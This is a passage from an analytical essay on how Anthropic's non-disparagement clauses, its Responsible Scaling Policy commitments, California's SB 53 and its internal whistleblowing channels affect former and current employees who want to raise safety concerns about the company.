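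Nanda asked in the thread whether this meant that Anthropic would still enforce old clauses against everything except safety concerns. He got no public answer, but when he asked the company to release him, it freed him from both the non-disparagement and non-disclosure clauses, and not only for safety concerns. He encouraged others to write to Anthropic's HR and legal departments but could not guarantee them the same result, and he still considered the company's position on other former staff unclear.

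This helps people who are willing to ask. But anyone who asks reveals that they may want to criticise Anthropic, which is awkward if they still need a reference or hope to work with its researchers. Nanda was also an easy person to release, since he broadly liked the company. OpenAI was more generous on this point, releasing most of its former staff without waiting for requests.

Mutual agreements caused some confusion. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would continue to honour its obligations under them. OpenAI had excluded mutual agreements from its release, so a signer might have feared that Anthropic was doing the same. McCandlish probably meant only that Anthropic would keep its own promise not to disparage former staff. Nanda's agreement was mutual, and Anthropic released him anyway. It is unclear whether the company is still obliged not to disparage him.

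### The commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic soon put similar promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a more permanent place than a forum comment. Anthropic (2023) had published version 1.0 of the RSP nine months before it says it began removing the clauses. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, added a passage headed "Employee agreements."

Anthropic kept the wording unchanged in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. The passage therefore stayed in the policy through a complete rewrite in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its much more central promise to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic updated the policy four times between April and July 2026, so there may already be a later version.

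Anthropic promises not to bind job candidates, employees or former employees to non-disparagement terms that might "impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about Anthropic". It also promises that any non-disparagement clause it offers will leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

Anthropic has therefore given up only non-disparagement clauses that are concealed or that cover safety. It could put a disclosed clause that exempts safety concerns back into every severance agreement. That would reverse what McCandlish said about standard agreements, but it probably wouldn't break the policy.

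Anthropic's commitment probably allows a clause with both exceptions, because Anthropic goes on to describe the clauses it may offer, which would make little sense if it had banned them all. The word "discourage" could be read more strictly, since even a clause with a safety exception discourages some legitimate warnings when a person who isn't sure whether her criticism counts as a safety concern keeps quiet.

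Because it includes the word "publicly", Anthropic's commitment also covers someone who talks to a newspaper or writes a blog post. British whistleblowing law and California's SB 53 mostly help people who go to their employer or the authorities.

The list of people covered does not include consultants, which is what Nanda's contract called him. Anthropic's promise about the clauses it offers is not limited to the people on that list, so a contractor is probably protected, but adding the word "contractors" to the list would remove the doubt.

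The commitment also doesn't cover ordinary confidentiality agreements, which may silence more people than non-disparagement clauses do, as Beth Barnes recalled of OpenAI. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models, to at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out too much. An employee who read the full report and then resigned could say that the public version was misleading, but probably couldn't reveal the missing passage that would prove it.

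Anthropic has written a simpler rule for the outside experts who review these reports. They must not disclose confidential information, but they may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review. If former staff had the same freedom, nobody would have to decide which of their criticisms were about safety.

### Four statements compared

Suppose a former employee wants to make four public statements, all true and none revealing confidential information. The table shows which of them she could make in three situations. In the first, she has signed Nanda's 2022 wording and Anthropic has promised nothing further. In the second, she has signed the same wording but can rely on the July 2024 promises, and has not asked for a release. In the third, she has signed a new agreement with the broadest non-disparagement clause that the RSP permits.

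| Statement | 2022 wording | July 2024 promises | RSP since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anthropic released a model before finishing its safety tests" | No, though she might be able to tell a regulator | Yes | Yes |
| "Anthropic lobbied against a good AI law" | Probably not | Uncertain | Uncertain, but more likely than under the 2024 promises |
| "My manager took credit for my work" | No | Uncertain: no promise covers it, but Anthropic has not said it would enforce the clause | No |
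| "I signed a non-disparagement clause" | No | Yes | Yes |

After a full release like Nanda's, she could make all four.

It is unclear whether the commitment covers the lobbying example, because "safety" can be read narrowly or broadly. AI laws determine which precautions a company must take, so someone who thinks Anthropic weakened such a law could reasonably call that a safety concern. Anthropic could reply that it lobbies on many subjects and that a disagreement about legislation is politics. The wording also matters a little, since McCandlish's promise was about "safety at Anthropic", which suggests conduct inside the company, while the RSP refers to "safety concerns about Anthropic", which fits lobbying better.

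In the discussion of Nanda's statement, several commenters were more worried about Anthropic's policy work than about its models. One had heard from people at AI policy organisations that the work was mostly counterproductive. Another feared that technical staff would notice problems with it but defer to colleagues because policy was not their field. A former employee with inside experience could add a lot to that argument, but she can't be sure she is allowed to.

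The complaint about the manager is easier to classify, but real complaints are often mixed. If the manager also pressed her team to skip tests, she could describe that pressure but might have to omit the rest of his behaviour, which could make her account less convincing. Federal labour law may help her if she worked in the United States and was not a supervisor, at least while the McLaren Macomb ruling stands.

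### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Anthropic does not define "safety concerns" in the commitment. The term seems to cover more than catastrophic risks, since Anthropic did not limit the passage to them. For example, a warning that Claude had given dangerous medical advice is plainly a safety concern in ordinary English. A narrower reading would exclude that warning because the commitment appears in the RSP, which is about catastrophic risks. Anthropic describes these in version 3.4 as the most severe harms, such as existential threats.

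The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means. In version 2.0, Anthropic also promised to follow the judgement of either this officer or the chief executive where the text was unintentionally ambiguous. The officer in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so he may have to decide whether criticism of his own company deserves protection.

His opinion matters less if Anthropic writes the exceptions into the contract, because a court would then interpret the contract and need not agree with him. The commitment seems to require this for new agreements, since it describes what the clause itself will allow.

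Someone with an older contract is in a weaker position. Her non-disparagement clause has no general safety exception, and the RSP is a voluntary policy rather than an agreement with her. If Anthropic sued, she could argue that she had relied on its public promises. Courts in England and the United States sometimes hold a company to a promise on that basis, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. This defence is reasonable, but she would need a lawyer to make it and could lose.

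Anthropic would be very unlikely to sue a former researcher over a safety warning, because the lawsuit would attract far more attention than the warning. But a clause can still silence people who are unsure of their legal position and have a lot to lose. A written release would remove that uncertainty in a way that a policy doesn't.

Anthropic can also change the policy, and former employees have no say in the changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its planned stock-market listing, the trust also generally elects and removes the directors who will make up a majority of the board. Weakening the commitment would therefore normally need support from at least some directors whom the trust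 had chosen.

In versions 2.0 and 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. In version 3.4 it promises to publish them "prior to or on" the effective date, so a change could apply on the day people first read about it. Such a change would not remove exceptions from contracts people had already signed, but it could hurt someone relying on the policy alone.

### What California law adds

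Anthropic cannot amend California's SB 53, but the law would protect only one of the four statements in the table, the safety warning. Even then, the speaker would have to be a covered employee and report the warning to the authorities or a suitable person inside the company, rather than to a newspaper.

The definition of a covered employee also fits current employees better than former ones. A departing safety researcher would have a good argument that a severance agreement cannot stop her from reporting what she learned at work, but this is less certain for her than for colleagues who stay.

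The law and the RSP do not cover the same dangers. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not a statutory one, and that it covers SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A concern could therefore qualify under the company's commitment but not under the law. The 2022 wording mostly suppressed public criticism, and former staff who want to criticize the company publicly still depend mainly on Anthropic's own promises.

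### Internal reporting and outside checks

Current staff can also report problems internally. In 2024, an Anthropic employee described in the LessWrong thread how he would use the company's anonymous line to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He would submit a report through an outside company's website, which he could also use from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic, and receive a password for exchanging messages with the investigators. The report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if he did not trust the officer. He admitted that if only one person could have known the facts, the company could do little to hide that person's identity, though it could promise not to retaliate.

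The commitment on employee agreements is part of the RSP, so staff can report violations of it as breaches of the policy. For example, someone in human resources who found a concealed clause in a new severance agreement could report it.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which had been campaigning since July for AI companies to publish such policies, gave it a mostly favourable first assessment. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed the company's promise to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, and counted Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish its policy, after OpenAI.

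AIWI also said Anthropic was the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems generous, because California had enacted SB 53 a few months earlier and AIWI's own campaign had more than 35 signatories.

The assessment covered openness, and AIWI had not yet judged how well the system protects people. AIWI was also still trying to clarify how far the policy covered outside research partners and what legal basis Anthropic had for calling internal reports protected. The policy deals only with breaches of the RSP. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published, although its *Voluntary Commitments* page mentions a whistleblowing and anti-retaliation policy for employees.

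As a reason for caution about internal channels in general, AIWI noted that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the US financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. A high percentage is unsurprising because 75% of the people in successful SEC cases had also gone to their company first, and an employer can hardly retaliate against someone it doesn't know about. The figures show that internal reporting can be risky, but not how often it leads to retaliation.

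In March, Anthropic (2026) posted a revised reporting policy that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, staff must be able to choose who receives a report, and at least one option must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones.

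One complaint from 2024 may still apply. A participant in the thread wanted staff to be able to reach a board member other than the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or his sister Daniela, the company's president. In the policy that AIWI read, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to the president. Version 3.4 requires at least one recipient of such a report to be a board member, but Daniela Amodei chairs the board, so the company could comply without giving staff a more independent contact.

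Anthropic has also promised to hire an outside reviewer roughly once a year to check whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. According to AIWI, Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its whistleblowing system during a review with METR. A reviewer could quite easily check the commitment on employee agreements by reading the severance templates and a sample of signed contracts. But Anthropic does not specify in the RSP whether this commitment is among the procedures the reviewer must examine.
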